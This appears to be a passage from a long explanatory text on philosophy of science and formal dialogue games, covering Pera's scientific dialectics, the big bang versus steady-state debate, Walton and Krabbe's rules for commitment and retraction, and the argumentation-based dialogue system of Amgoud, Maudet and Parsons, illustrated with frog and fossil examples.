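An investigator who interprets a reading alone still relies on calibrations, theories and standards of accuracy that other people worked out, and the interpretation becomes part of science only if others accept it.

This is why Pera includes both nature and the community. Without the community, nature would have to dictate the answer, and the investigator would need a method for reading it off correctly. Without nature, a debate could end wherever its participants happened to agree. The publisher's summary in Chicago Reference's *The Discourses of Science* rejects both pictures, of science as a mirror of nature and as a cultural construct. (McBurney and Parsons later gave nature a formal role in a game of their own, though it acts only through the other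 participants.)

Unlike Rescher's determiner, who stands outside the dispute, Pera's community both raises objections and gives the verdict. This is closer to real science, where a paper's referees often work on the same problem, but it means the judges may have a stake in the outcome.

### What the community takes for granted

Pera's rules for these debates, which he calls "scientific dialectics", consist of a substantive base and a set of procedural rules. The base is everything the community lets people use as a premise without further argument. *Argumentation Theory and the Recent Philosophy of Science* (Da Silva and Rehg, 1997) lists its contents. The examples here, from cosmology around 1950, are only illustrations.

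| Substantive factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts | The light of distant galaxies is shifted towards the red |
| Well-established theories | General relativity |
| Metaphysical assumptions | The same laws of physics hold everywhere |
| Values | Simplicity, elegance, fruitfulness |
| Shared preferences | Other things equal, a testable theory is better than an untestable one |
| Presumptions | Anyone who denies the conservation of energy has to give a reason |

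These factors connect evidence to conclusions. In the shell dispute, "radiocarbon dates are ordinarily right" would belong in the base. The base resembles what Prakken calls the context of a dialogue, a fixed body of knowledge that nobody may dispute. It differs in that scientists do argue about what belongs in the base.

They also argue about how much each factor matters. Pera calls the current ranking and interpretation of the factors their "configuration", which varies between groups and periods. According to Pera, Darwin waited years to publish because other naturalists did not yet accept that species change into other species, as his theory assumed. The same argument would have been weaker in 1844 than in 1859. Historians disagree about why Darwin waited, but the example shows how an unchanged argument can get stronger when its audience's assumptions change.

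The factors change much less than their ranking does. Pera thinks that most of them, such as accuracy, coherence and agreement with observation, go back to the Greeks, and that Galileo and his successors endorsed them.

### How a side loses

Da Silva describes Pera's model of an exchange. One speaker puts forward a thesis. The other may agree, disagree or ask for reasons. Once the first speaker gives a reason, the second has several options:

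- argue that the reason actually counts against the thesis
- reject the reason
- accept the reason, but add others that together with it defeat the thesis
- propose a different thesis that fits all the reasons given so far

The first speaker must then either withdraw the thesis and leave the debate, or modify it, add reasons and start again. Most of this is familiar from Rescher, where a speaker who draws a distinction also grants a reason and adds to it. The last option is more specific to science, where critics often have a rival theory.

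The basic way to win is refutation. One side takes something the other has conceded, adds a factor from the shared base, and derives the negation of the other's thesis. Pera also lists eight other ways to lose:

| A side loses if it... | What a judge has to know |
|---|---|
| gives no reasons that belong to the substantive base | the base |
| has the burden of proof and shifts it to the other side | who has the burden |
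| leaves unanswered a problem it has recognised as relevant | that side's commitments |
| contradicts something it has admitted or presupposed, or that follows from its concessions, and cannot resolve the contradiction | that side's commitments |
| denies a factor in the current configuration of the base | the base |
| denies a presupposition that it accepts itself | that side's commitments |
| ends up asserting something contrary to an accepted presupposition | the base |
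| has conceded something from which the other side proves its own thesis | that side's commitments |

A commitment store would hold much of what the judge needs. The judge would also need a record of what the community accepts, but Pera doesn't explain how anyone would keep it.

Pera then defines a winning strategy as one that keeps to the rules, starts from the other side's concessions and the shared factors, and forces the other side to assent, fall silent or withdraw. One argument is stronger than another if it rests on more of the shared factors, or on more important ones. A theory is rationally acceptable if good arguments support it, or if the arguments for it are stronger than those for its rival.

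Pera's philosophical model is not a complete protocol, because it doesn't specify whose turn it is, how each move changes a player's commitments, or who decides whether something belongs to the base. Nobody could program a computer to referee a debate from these rules alone. Although Pera describes science as a debate among three parties, only two speakers make moves in the exchange above. Nature enters through the accepted facts, and the community through the base and the verdict. In an earlier paper, *From Methodology to Dialectics* (1987), Pera called the approach "still tentative".

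### The big bang against the steady state

One of Pera's historical cases is the dispute between two theories of the expanding universe. On the big bang theory, the universe was once hot and dense and has been thinning out ever since. In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed instead that the universe has always looked much as it does now, because new matter forms as the galaxies move apart. If one applies Pera's rules to the main events, the debate goes roughly like this:

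1. The steady-state side claims that the universe looks the same, on the largest scale, at every place and every time. This is the perfect cosmological principle.
2. The critics ask for a reason to accept it.
3. The steady-state side answers that either the principle holds or the laws of physics vary with time and place, in which case cosmology is impossible.
4. The critics propose a third possibility, that the universe changes while its laws stay the same.
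5. The steady-state side points to an accepted fact. The measured rate of expansion put the big bang about two billion years ago, but geologists had found that the Earth was older than that.
6. The big bang side rejects the measurement. In 1952 Walter Baade announced that astronomers had badly underestimated the distances to other galaxies, which roughly doubled the age of the universe. Later corrections increased it further.
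7. The critics object that new matter would violate a conservation law. The steady-state side replies that the rate it needs is far too small for any laboratory to detect, so the experiments behind the law don't rule it out.
8. The big bang side brings in counts of radio sources. Faint sources are mostly far away, so astronomers see them as they were long ago, and Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge found too many of them for a universe that never changes.
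9. The big bang side brings in the microwave hiss, which two of its theorists had predicted in 1948. Hoyle suggests that it is old starlight that dust has absorbed and sent out again.

Pera uses the argument at step 3 to show that logical form alone doesn't determine whether an argument is good. "Either *p* or *q*, and not *q*, so *p*" is always valid, but this use of it works only if nobody can find a third option.

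Step 8 took years, and it shows why the community has to be a party to the debate. Ryle first announced an excess of faint sources in 1955. Astronomers in Sydney surveyed part of the same sky and could not find most of his sources there, and many turned out to be errors caused by the telescope's blurred view. A more careful Cambridge count in 1961 still showed an excess. Other astronomers' checks of the catalogue changed what counted as a fact, even though the sky stayed the same.

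By Pera's definitions, the balance of shared factors decided the dispute. By the late 1960s the big bang side could appeal to the counts of radio sources and the cosmic background radiation, and it had resolved the problem of the universe seeming younger than the Earth. The steady-state side still had an elegant principle, but most cosmologists gave that less weight than agreement with observation. No single step in the debate refuted the steady-state theory.

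The case is also hard to fit to Pera's definitions. Hoyle did not assent, fall silent or withdraw for good, and he kept defending modified versions of the steady-state theory until close to his death in 2001. If winning means forcing every opponent to stop, the big bang theory has not won. It is rationally acceptable only because Pera also allows a theory to be accepted when its arguments are stronger than its rival's.

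The ways of losing don't fit very well either. A side loses if it denies a factor in the current base, and the conservation law was surely part of the base in 1948. Read strictly, the rule would have ended the debate at step 7. Galileo would also have lost, since his opponents took it for granted that the Earth stands still. The most sensible repair is to let a side deny one factor if it can appeal to others that the community ranks higher. A great deal then depends on the ranking, which the community sets.

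### Is the verdict more than agreement?

The main objection to Pera is that a community's verdict may be mere consensus. *A Role For Dialectic In Science Studies* (2006) quotes the sociologist David Bloor's definition of knowledge as "whatever people take to be knowledge". Pera doesn't want to agree with Bloor, but in Pera's model the community keeps the base, ranks its contents and gives the verdict. Rehg points out that a winning strategy, as Pera defines it, ends in a social event in which one side stops talking. People may stop for reasons unrelated to the strength of their arguments, such as retirement or lack of funding.

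Pera replies that the debate is less closed than this suggests. Two groups may rank the factors differently, but both inherit them from the same long tradition, so each can find premises that the other accepts. Pera also counts a change of theory as progress only if it comes from an "honest victory", in which the winners had the stronger arguments.

This is a good answer to the extreme view that each period has its own standards and nobody can argue across them. It is less convincing when both sides accept the same factors but disagree about their weight. A cosmologist who cared most about simplicity could reasonably have stayed with the steady-state theory longer than one who cared most about radio counts, and the shared tradition doesn't show which of them was right.

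Pera's definitions refer only to facts that the community accepts, so nature can affect the outcome of a debate only through those facts. The hiss in the antenna would have continued whatever cosmologists agreed on, but it could affect the outcome only because they thought it needed explaining.

A related problem, according to McBurney and Parsons, is that Pera's model would fit many human dialogues, most of which don't share science's success in explaining and predicting things. They attribute part of that success to the norms that anyone may contest a proposed explanation and that every accepted explanation stays open to defeat. They regard both norms as necessary but not sufficient.

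William Rehg, a philosopher at Saint Louis University, thinks that Pera fails to connect the logic of scientific arguments with the social process that decides between them. He also objects that Pera hardly discusses how to organise the scientific community, even though the worth of its verdict depends on that. Rehg's own view adapts the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work on the conditions for rational discussion. Zenker (2009) reports in *Treating Kuhn’s Gap with Critical Contextualism* that Rehg's later reading of Pera adds a condition about the future. One argument is more cogent than another if the community judges it stronger after rational discussion and does not reverse that judgement in later rational discussion. The community's present verdict is therefore only a presumption, and the whole community can be mistaken, although nobody can check at the time whether the verdict will last.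 As in every dialogue game, a winning argument may also still be wrong.

In the 1997 paper, Rehg proposes looking at what scientists have to decide, which is usually what to work on next rather than which of two finished theories to choose. Often, two or three theories each explain the evidence imperfectly. In deciding what to work on, it can be reasonable to rely on expert authority or trust in colleagues, even though these would be poor evidence that a theory is true. This somewhat weakens the objection, because social influences on a decision need not make it irrational. But it partly addresses a different question, since a community may have good reasons to fund work on a theory that is false.

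Rehg's 2009 book, *Cogent Science in Context*, looks more closely at how a community reaches its verdict. One case is the group that searched for the top quark in 1993 and 1994 at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. In one part of the analysis, the group expected about three candidate events even if no top quarks were present, and found seven. The chance of getting at least seven without top quarks was about 4%. But some members suspected that the group had chosen its cuts, the thresholds for counting an event as a candidate, after seeing which choice gave the best result. If so, the 4% figure was misleading. The members argued over whether to claim a discovery, claim only evidence, or make no interesting claim, and settled on evidence.

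Looking at the data too early would not have changed the numbers, but it would have changed how much they supported the conclusion. The group could determine that support only by examining its own procedure. For Rehg, the quality of an argument therefore depends partly on the quality of the discussion that produced it. A community's agreement deserves more trust if the discussion was open and free of coercion.

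The reviewer of *Cogent Science in Context* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this solves the problem. A compromise may reflect good reasons or intimidation. We need a view of what rational discussion is before we can tell which institutions produce it, and that view may be just another consensus.

The doubt is fair in general, but it seems too strong for the Fermilab case. The rule against looking at the data before choosing the cuts rests on more than physicists' agreement. Anyone can test it by simulating collisions that contain no top quarks, choosing the cuts after looking at the results, and counting how often a false signal appears.

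## How do Walton and Krabbe's games handle commitment and retraction?

Several of Pera's ways to lose a debate depend on what a side has already admitted. They apply only if the side can't take the admission back, and Pera doesn't explain when it can. That question is a main theme of *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. Walton wrote mostly about fallacies and everyday argument, and Krabbe was a logician in the tradition of Paul Lorenzen. Their book contains a game that is lenient about retraction, one that forbids nearly all of it, and one that combines the two.

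### The problem of retraction

Suppose a physicist agrees that a detector is properly calibrated. A colleague builds an argument on this, and the physicist, disliking the conclusion, says that perhaps the calibration was off. If players may always retract premises like this, nobody can be held to anything, because every argument needs premises that the other side will still accept at the end. Hamblin's games have this weakness. Walton (1993) points out in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that a player could keep answering "no commitment" to every question.

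Forbidding retraction would be worse. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, which summarizes and extends the book's treatment, Krabbe (1999) notes that a discussion that resolves a disagreement always ends with a retraction, because either the proponent gives up the claim or the opponent gives up the doubt. Players who discover that their commitments are inconsistent also have to drop something. Without retraction, players could not learn from a debate anything that conflicted with what they had already said.

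According to Krabbe, the right rule for retraction depends on the type of dialogue and the type of commitment a player wants to withdraw. He thinks players should face a small penalty even when a retraction is allowed.

### Is scientific debate persuasion or inquiry?

Walton and Krabbe classify dialogues by the situation at the start, what each participant wants, and the aim they share.

| Type | Starting situation | Each participant's aim | Shared aim |
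|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinion | Persuade the other side | Resolve the conflict |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof, or show that one fails | More knowledge, and agreement on it |
| Deliberation | A need to act | Influence the decision | Reach a decision |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | Get the best deal | Reach a deal |
| Information-seeking | One person lacks information that another may have | Obtain, give or hide information | Spread the information |
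| Quarrel | Open antagonism | Hit out at the other side | A working truce |

Walton describes inquiry as cumulative, meaning that participants generally may not retract. They try to prove a proposition from premises already known to be true, or to establish that the evidence is insufficient, and they investigate thoroughly enough that nobody should need to take anything back later. Walton compares this to an Aristotelian demonstration. Of the dialogue types, inquiry sounds most like science. Penzias and Wilson, for example, had no thesis to defend when they first heard the hiss in their antenna, and only wanted to know where it came from. But little research meets Walton's standard. Without retraction, there would have been no way to remove the mistaken radio sources that the Cambridge astronomers announced in 1955.

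Disputes over published claims fit persuasion better than inquiry, since somebody defends a claim that others doubt. Walton and Krabbe expect people conducting an inquiry to settle their disagreements through persuasion dialogues, so a research project can begin as an inquiry and shift to persuasion once someone proposes an explanation. They give no separate rules for inquiry, but Black later supplied some in a doctoral thesis and proved that the resulting dialogues are sound and complete relative to a benchmark.

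A scientific debate can also involve other types of dialogue. The Fermilab group that chose between claiming a discovery and claiming evidence was arguing about statistics, but it was also deliberating about what to publish, and it may have been negotiating. Shifts between types can cause mistakes because the same words can create different commitments. Walton notes that a concession in a negotiation is a sacrifice made in the hope of getting something back, and it doesn't imply that any proposition is true. If a member of the group accepted the word "evidence" only to get the paper out, a colleague could not fairly quote this later as an admission that the data were weak. Walton explains several traditional fallacies as shifts of this kind. For example, a threat may be a legitimate tactic in bargaining, but it is out of place in a discussion of whether a claim is true.

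### Kinds of commitment

Suppose an Ecologist claims that a species of frog has died out in a certain valley, and a Critic doubts it. Five propositions come up:

- *gone*: the frog no longer lives in the valley.
- *silent*: no frog called in the valley this spring.
- *calling*: where the species is present, its males call every spring.
- *files*: the sound files from the valley's automatic recorders contain no frog calls.
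- *no DNA*: water from the valley's ponds contained none of the frog's DNA.

An assertion is a commitment that a player must defend if challenged. A concession only lets the other side use the proposition as a premise. If the Critic agrees to *files* when asked, the Ecologist may build on it but may not demand that the Critic prove it. Krabbe considers that demand a subtle straw man, since the Critic never asserted *files*. A player who asserts a proposition also concedes it, but can concede a proposition without asserting it. A player can therefore stop defending a proposition and still let the other side use it.

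Krabbe divides concessions further, according to how hard they are to withdraw.

| Commitment | Must the holder defend it? | Can the holder withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes, if challenged | Usually, and without explaining why, but other reasons may have to go as well |
| Free concession | No | Yes in a permissive dialogue, without explaining why |
| Presumption | No | Yes, but the holder must justify the withdrawal |
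| Principle | No | Not during this dialogue |
| Axiom | No | Only by abandoning the dialogue |

Presumptions work much as they do for Rescher. If both players presume that the laboratory's DNA test works, a Critic who questions the test has to say what is wrong with it. An axiom is something both players have agreed to take for granted throughout the dialogue, such as the ordinary rules of statistics, though players in another dialogue could debate it.

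Principles come mainly from "dark-side" commitments, which a player has not stated in the dialogue and may not be aware of, but which others can infer from what the player has said and done elsewhere. Suppose the Critic doubts that missing DNA means a missing frog, but last year surveyed other ponds and concluded from missing DNA that some had no newts. The Ecologist can ask, "Do you seriously question that?" If the proposition is one of the Critic's dark-side commitments, the Critic must concede it and cannot retract it for the rest of the dialogue.

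Walton calls this the "maieutic" function of dialogue, after the Greek for skill in midwifery. Even when nobody wins, the players may learn what they had been assuming. That seems useful in science, where people often discover their assumptions only when a colleague from another field asks about them.

Nobody can inspect a player's dark-side commitments. Wells and Reed, who rewrote the permissive game in a language for computers, found rules for checking whether a proposition is in a player's dark-side store but none for putting it there. Prakken leaves dark-side commitments out of his restatement because they are hard to model when even their holder may not know about them. With dark-side commitments, a transcript is also no longer enough to check whether a move was legal. The newt survey is a fair substitute for inspecting the Critic's dark-side commitments, but the Critic could reply that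 newts shed more DNA than frogs, and the game has no procedure for deciding how general the old commitment was.

Fixing these commitments is also awkward for science, because deeply held assumptions are sometimes the ones that need to change. In the 1960s many geologists gave up the assumption that the continents do not move. A geologist who had just conceded it as a principle would have to close the dialogue and start another to retract it. Krabbe allows this, so participants can still learn, but they cannot make the most interesting revisions within a single dialogue.

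### The permissive game

PPD0 (for "permissive persuasion dialogue") has two players, White and Black. In a preparatory phase, each may declare some assertions and concessions, and Black must declare at least one assertion. Each player is the proponent of their own initial assertions and the opponent of the other player's. White then makes the first move.

| Move | Effect or required reply |
|---|---|
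| Concede *p* | Adds *p* to the speaker's concessions |
| Challenge *p* | The other player must argue for *p* or withdraw it |
| Argue *p* since S | Adds S, and the conditional "if S, then *p*", to the speaker's assertions and concessions |
| Ask the other player to concede *p* | The other player concedes *p* or declines |
| "Do you seriously question *p*?" | The other player must concede *p* if it is on their dark side, and otherwise may decline |
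| Demand a resolution of *p* and *q*, which conflict | The other player must withdraw one of them |
| Withdraw *p* as an assertion | Removes *p* from the speaker's assertions only |
| Withdraw *p* as a concession | Removes *p* from the speaker's concessions, and from their assertions if it is there |

A player can make several moves in one turn, and must reply to everything in the other player's last turn except concessions. A player replying to an argument must concede or challenge every premise, including the unstated conditional. Players must withdraw their concession of a point before they can challenge it. A player who has conceded a point and later uses it as a premise takes on the burden of defending it.

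A player whose commitments imply one of the other player's assertions must either concede the assertion or withdraw one of the commitments that imply it. A retraction succeeds only if the player's remaining commitments do not imply the retracted proposition.

According to Prakken, the dialogue ends after a preset number of turns. The rules for winning are the same as in pure persuasion. If neither player has conceded or retracted a disputed assertion by then, nobody wins.

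### Withdrawing a premise

The Ecologist plays Black in this example and has declared *gone*. The Critic plays White and has declared nothing. An arrow stands for "if … then".

| Turn | Ecologist's assertions | Critic's concessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critic challenges *gone* | *gone* | none |
| 2. Ecologist argues *gone* since *silent* and *calling* | *gone*, *silent*, *calling*, (*silent* and *calling* → *gone*) | none |
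| 3. Critic concedes *calling* and the conditional, and challenges *silent* | unchanged | *calling*, (*silent* and *calling* → *gone*) |
| 4. Ecologist argues *silent* since *files* | the same, plus *files*, (*files* → *silent*) | unchanged |
| 5. Critic concedes *files* and challenges (*files* → *silent*) | unchanged | the same, plus *files* |
| 6. Ecologist withdraws (*files* → *silent*) and *silent*, then argues *gone* since *no DNA* | *gone*, *no DNA*, (*no DNA* → *gone*) | unchanged |

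Before turn 6, the Ecologist checked the equipment and found that the recorders had switched off at night, when this frog calls. The Ecologist withdrew two propositions but lost five, because of a rule Walton and Krabbe call internal stability adjustment. When a player withdraws a reason, the rule also removes the other premises that worked together with it in the same argument, and any reasons the player had given to support it. If any of those had its own support, the rule removes that too, and so on.

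*Calling* was dropped because it was only useful together with *silent*. The Ecologist may still think that male frogs call every spring, but challenging this now would be pointless, and Krabbe would treat the challenge as another straw man. *Files* was dropped because it was only there to support *silent*. The files still contain no calls, and the Ecologist can go on conceding this without having to defend it.

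The adjustment does not extend to the conclusion. The Ecologist's thesis, *Gone*, remains an assertion even though the argument for it has collapsed. Because the thesis had been challenged, the Ecologist needed another argument for it, which the DNA evidence provided at turn 6.

Read literally, the original rule in the book removed too much. If the Ecologist had offered the recordings and the DNA at turn 2 as independent reasons for *gone*, the rule would have removed the DNA evidence when the recordings failed. After a comment from Chris Reed, Krabbe restricted the rule to premises that depend on one another. The correction matters in science, where people often look for independent evidence so that a claim can survive the loss of some of it, and Rescher compared arguments of this kind to ropes.

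*A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014) describes a simpler game with a harsher retraction rule. The player defending a claim may offer only one argument. Retracting it removes the premise and its link to the conclusion, and the critic may then claim victory. Under that rule, the Ecologist would have lost because of a problem with the batteries or the timer, without having used the DNA results.

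Concessions also constrain the Critic, even when they can be withdrawn. Suppose that at turn 5 the Critic had also conceded (*files* → *silent*). The Critic's concessions would then imply *silent*, and through it *gone*. To go on doubting *gone*, the Critic would have to withdraw one of the premises that lead to it. If that premise had been supported by an argument the Critic accepted, they would have to withdraw part of that argument too. Walton and Krabbe call this external stability adjustment. Eventually the Critic may reach a presumption, which they would have to give a reason for dropping, a principle, which they can't drop at all, or an assertion that one of their own arguments needs.

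### The rigorous game

Sometimes the players disagree about what follows from their commitments. The Critic might make all four concessions, refuse to withdraw any of them, and still deny that they imply *gone*. RPD0 (for "rigorous persuasion dialogue") is meant for disputes like this, and its rules come from Lorenzen's dialogues.

Devereux and Reed, in *Strategic Argumentation in Rigorous Persuasion Dialogue*, describe the roles as very unequal. The proponent always has the initiative, and the opponent must either concede or challenge what the proponent puts forward. The opponent cannot retract concessions. The proponent may question the opponent about existing concessions and put forward a limited number of new propositions. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the proposal or becomes inconsistent, for example by challenging something already conceded. The opponent wins if the proponent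 runs out of ways to defend the proposal.

With the Critic's four concessions fixed, the game goes like this:

1. The Critic challenges *gone*.
2. The Ecologist asserts *files* and asks the Critic to apply (*files* → *silent*). The Critic must challenge *files* or concede *silent*. Challenging *files* would lose at once, because the Critic has already conceded it, so the Critic concedes *silent*.
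3. The Ecologist asserts *silent* and *calling* and asks the Critic to apply the other conditional. The Critic has conceded both halves, so challenging either would lose. The only other reply is to concede *gone*, which also loses.

In Devereux and Reed's version of the game, if an opponent challenges something they have already conceded, the proponent can defeat them by saying "You said so yourself!"

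The Ecologist's retraction at turn 6 has no counterpart here. In the permissive game, the Ecologist put forward evidence and could replace it when it failed. In the rigorous game, the Ecologist has no evidence to withdraw, because a simple proposition such as *silent* is useful only once the Critic has conceded it. If the Critic learned about the recorders between steps 2 and 3, it would make no difference, because the game tests only whether *gone* follows from what the Critic had conceded.

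### Combining the two

CPD, the complex game, starts under permissive rules but allows rigorous dialogues within it. If one player thinks the other's position implies a claim that the other refuses to concede, the first player can demand a rigorous dialogue about that claim. If the first player wins, the second must concede the claim. If the first player loses, the permissive dialogue resumes where it left off.

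The concession that a player makes on losing a rigorous dialogue has to last, or the dialogue would be useless. The player can later withdraw it only by also withdrawing at least one of the original concessions that the winner used. In the frog dispute, once the players return to the permissive part, the Critic can finally use the news about the recorders to withdraw (*files* → *silent*) and, with it, *gone*. The Critic can't keep all four concessions and still doubt *gone*.

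This seems a sensible division of labour, and scientists do something like it when they stop arguing about data to check a derivation. But it relies on the players reasoning well. An opponent who reasons perfectly will lose a rigorous dialogue only if their concessions imply the proposal. Devereux and Reed point out that a proponent may also win by tricking a less careful opponent into an inconsistency. In the combined game, an opponent who lost through such a mistake would have to retract a good concession to doubt the proposal again.

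### A deductive logic for defeasible claims

Both of Walton and Krabbe's games use deductive logic. If the Critic's four concessions imply *gone*, they still imply it after someone adds "the recorders were off at night", and *gone* no longer follows only if someone withdraws a premise. Claims in these games are therefore open to revision because the players can change their commitments, not because the arguments are defeasible.

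This works reasonably well for the player who made the argument. The Ecologist discovered the fault, withdrew the conditional and moved on. But another team planning to use the same recorders would want to know whether the conditional failed because of an unusual circumstance or was unsound from the start, and the commitment store only shows that (*files* → *silent*) is missing.

It works less well for a Critic who discovers the fault. Prakken tried to play his conversation about the car with airbags in PPD0 and got stuck at the reply that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters, because the game does not allow counterarguments. The Critic in the frog dispute can likewise ask why silent files mean that no frog called, but has no move for arguing that the recorders were off. They could have declared an opposing assertion before the game began, such as "the frog still lives in the valley",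 and argued for that, but this claim is much stronger than their evidence supports.

The Critic can also too easily make a challenge without giving a counterargument. Hardly any evidence strictly implies that a frog is absent from a whole valley, so the Critic can always challenge the conditional, and then the next one, until the turns run out with no winner. Presumptions would help, since a Critic who rejected a standard method would have to say why. Krabbe's account allows them, but PPD0 tracks only assertions, concessions and dark-side commitments, so someone would have to add rules for presumptions.

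The games also record only whether a proposition is in a player's store, not how well it is supported. *Gone* looks the same in the Ecologist's store whether it rests on recordings, DNA, or both. The Ecologist could assert "the frog has probably gone" instead, but nothing in the logic determines how probable that is or how much the claim should weaken when the recordings fail. The different kinds of commitment don't show support either, because they differ only in how hard a proposition is to withdraw. *Files* is a free concession, although anyone can check it by listening, while players may adopt an axiom merely to start the discussion.

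Devereux and Reed replaced the propositional logic of the rigorous game, RPD0, with a record of which arguments attack which others, so that an argument can be accepted, defeated and later reinstated as more arguments are added. In RPD0, the proponent risks nothing by getting the opponent to accept more, apart from wasting a limited supply of questions. In the new game, doing so can make the proponent lose. In their example, the opponent has an argument against the proposal, and the proponent has two ways to attack it. The proponent picks an attacking argument that, combined with what the opponent already knows, also counts against the proposal. The opponent accepts it, and the proponent loses a game that the other attack might have won.

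## How do Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons tie moves to arguments?

In Walton and Krabbe's games, a player may assert something without having a reason for it, and needs one only if the other player asks. Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons (2000), in *Modelling dialogues using argumentation*, proposed a stricter rule for software agents, which are programs that act on their own and sometimes have to settle disagreements with other programs. Under this rule, a player may assert or accept a proposition only if they have an acceptable argument for it. An argument is acceptable if it survives, or has a defence against, every attack the player can build from the information available to them.

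### Mackenzie's game DC

Most of the moves come from DC, a game that Mackenzie published in 1979 in a study of question-begging. Its two players have the same rights. They can claim, challenge, question and retract propositions, and can demand that the other player resolve an inconsistency. Mackenzie had attended Hamblin's seminar and, like Hamblin, treats silence as consent, so a hearer can escape commitment to a claim only by challenging it.

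DC has a way to stop players from arguing in a circle. As Prakken describes it, a challenge to *p* puts "why *p*?" into the challenger's store, and while it is there the other player may not claim *p*. Suppose White claims *p*, Black challenges it, and White offers *q* as the reason. If Black then challenges *q*, White can't offer *p* as the reason for *q*.

Players also have to address the obvious consequences of what they have said. If Black challenges *p* while holding commitments that imply it in one step, White can demand that Black either claim *p* or give up one of those commitments. Mackenzie ignores implications that take several steps, because people often miss them.

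But DC does little to keep players on the subject. In one dialogue that Prakken constructs, which the rules allow, White claims *p*, Black claims *q*, White asks about *r*, Black claims not-*r*, and White retracts *s*. Mackenzie gave no rules for ending the game or winning it. He also let players make claims without any grounds, a problem that Amgoud and colleagues addressed.

### Arguments, attacks and ranks

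In the 2000 system, each player has a set of private beliefs, which may contradict one another. An argument is a pair (H, *h*), where H is a set of premises and *h* is a conclusion, that meets three conditions:

- H is consistent.
- H entails *h* in ordinary deductive logic.
- No smaller part of H entails *h*.

Without the consistency condition, a player with one pair of conflicting beliefs could argue for any claim, because a contradiction entails everything. The last condition keeps out irrelevant premises.

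Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons allow only premise attacks, in which one argument's conclusion negates a premise of the other. A separate attack on conclusions would add little, because if two arguments have contradictory conclusions, their premises can't all be true together. A player can therefore always turn the conflict into an attack on a premise.

Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons sort facts into numbered layers by how trustworthy they are, with the most trusted in layer 1. An argument's level is the highest layer number among its premises, so an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. Rescher had a similar rule for plausibility. An argument defends itself against an attacker if it is strictly stronger. If the two are equally strong, it needs another argument to defend it.

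Other arguments can defend an argument A against attackers that A is not strong enough to resist by itself. A set of arguments defends A if, for every such attacker B, the set contains an argument that attacks B and that B is not strong enough to resist.

Acceptable arguments can then be found in rounds. The first round admits every argument that has no attackers or is stronger than all of them. The next round adds the arguments that those defend, and so on until a round adds nothing. If F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, the acceptable arguments are

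F(∅) ∪ F(F(∅)) ∪ F(F(F(∅))) ∪ …

This construction adapts work that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol later added the ranking. The construction starts from the empty set, so two weak arguments can't be accepted merely because they defend each other.

### A fossil with a doubtful label

Amgoud and colleagues illustrate the definitions with four facts written only as symbols. These can be read as conflicting records about a museum fossil. The Cretaceous was the last period of the dinosaurs.

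| Layer | Fact | Reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not-*a* | The fossil did not come from the lower bed | The collector's field notebook |
| 2 | *a* | The fossil came from the lower bed | The museum's label |
| 2 | *a* implies *b* | If it came from the lower bed, it is Cretaceous | A geological map |
| 3 | not-*b* | The fossil is not Cretaceous | A visitor's guess |

The calculation goes like this:

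1. The notebook gives an argument for not-*a* at level 1. The label gives an argument for *a* at level 2, which attacks it. The notebook is stronger, so not-*a* is acceptable in the first round.
2. The label and the map together give an argument for *b* at level 2. The notebook attacks its premise *a* and is stronger. No acceptable argument attacks the notebook, so *b* is never acceptable.
3. The guess gives an argument for not-*b* at level 3. The argument for *b* attacks it and is stronger, so the guess can't defend itself. But the notebook attacks the argument for *b*, and so not-*b* is acceptable in the second round.

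The least trusted fact in the collection is therefore acceptable. The notebook removed the only objection to the visitor's guess but gave no reason to think the guess was right. Most palaeontologists would say they don't know how old the fossil is. In this system, "acceptable" means only that no objection succeeds, so a claim can be acceptable with almost nothing in its favour.

Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons give a test that lets a player check one argument without calculating the whole set. The test is a small game that the player can run alone, similar to what Rescher's lone inquirer does. One side puts forward the argument and defends it, and the other side attacks. The defender may not repeat an argument, and each defence must defeat the attack before it without being defeated by that attack in return. The argument passes if the defender has an answer to every line of attack. For the visitor's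 guess, the attacker uses the label and the map, the defender replies with the notebook, and the attacker has no argument strong enough to answer it.

### The moves and their conditions

Each player judges whether an argument is acceptable by reasoning from their own private beliefs and everything in both stores. Here *p* and *q* are propositions, and S is the set of premises of an argument.

| Move | Condition for making it | Permitted replies | Change to the speaker's store |
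|---|---|---|---|
| Assert *p* | The speaker has an acceptable argument for *p* | Accept *p*, assert not-*p*, challenge *p* | Adds *p* |
| Assert S | The argument with premises S is acceptable to the speaker | Accept S, assert the negation of a premise, challenge a premise | Adds S |
| Accept *p* | The speaker has an acceptable argument for *p* | Any permitted move | Adds *p* |
| Accept S | The speaker has an acceptable argument for each member of S | Any permitted move | Adds S |
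| Challenge *p* | None | Assert S, where S supports *p* | None |
| Question *p* | None | Assert *p*, assert not-*p*, question *q* | None |

No move changes the hearer's store. Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons dropped Mackenzie's rule that silence means consent and added an explicit move for accepting. They also dropped retraction because they had not found it useful.

A player may challenge any proposition, including one they believe. A player who is asked a question must answer yes or no, or ask another question. Players cannot say "I don't know", though Parsons and others added that option in later versions.

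### How disclosure changes what players can accept

Suppose a Geologist and a Curator disagree about the fossil. The Geologist has seen the label and the map. The Curator has read the notebook and heard the visitor's guess. *Lower* stands for "the fossil came from the lower bed" and *Cretaceous* for "the fossil is Cretaceous". At the start, the Geologist has an acceptable argument for *Cretaceous*, and the Curator has one for its negation.

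The Geologist's opening claim is a conclusion and not one of the original four facts, so it needs a place in the ranking. In this example it goes into a new layer 4, below everything else.

| Move | What the hearer can now accept |
|---|---|
| 1. Geologist asserts *Cretaceous* | The Curator can't accept it, because even the visitor's guess is stronger than the bare claim |
| 2. Curator challenges *Cretaceous* | No change |
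| 3. Geologist asserts *lower* and "if *lower*, then *Cretaceous*" | The Curator can accept the conditional, but not *lower*, because of the notebook |
| 4. Curator asserts not *lower* | The Geologist can accept this, because the notebook is stronger than the label |
| 5. Geologist accepts not *lower* | No change |
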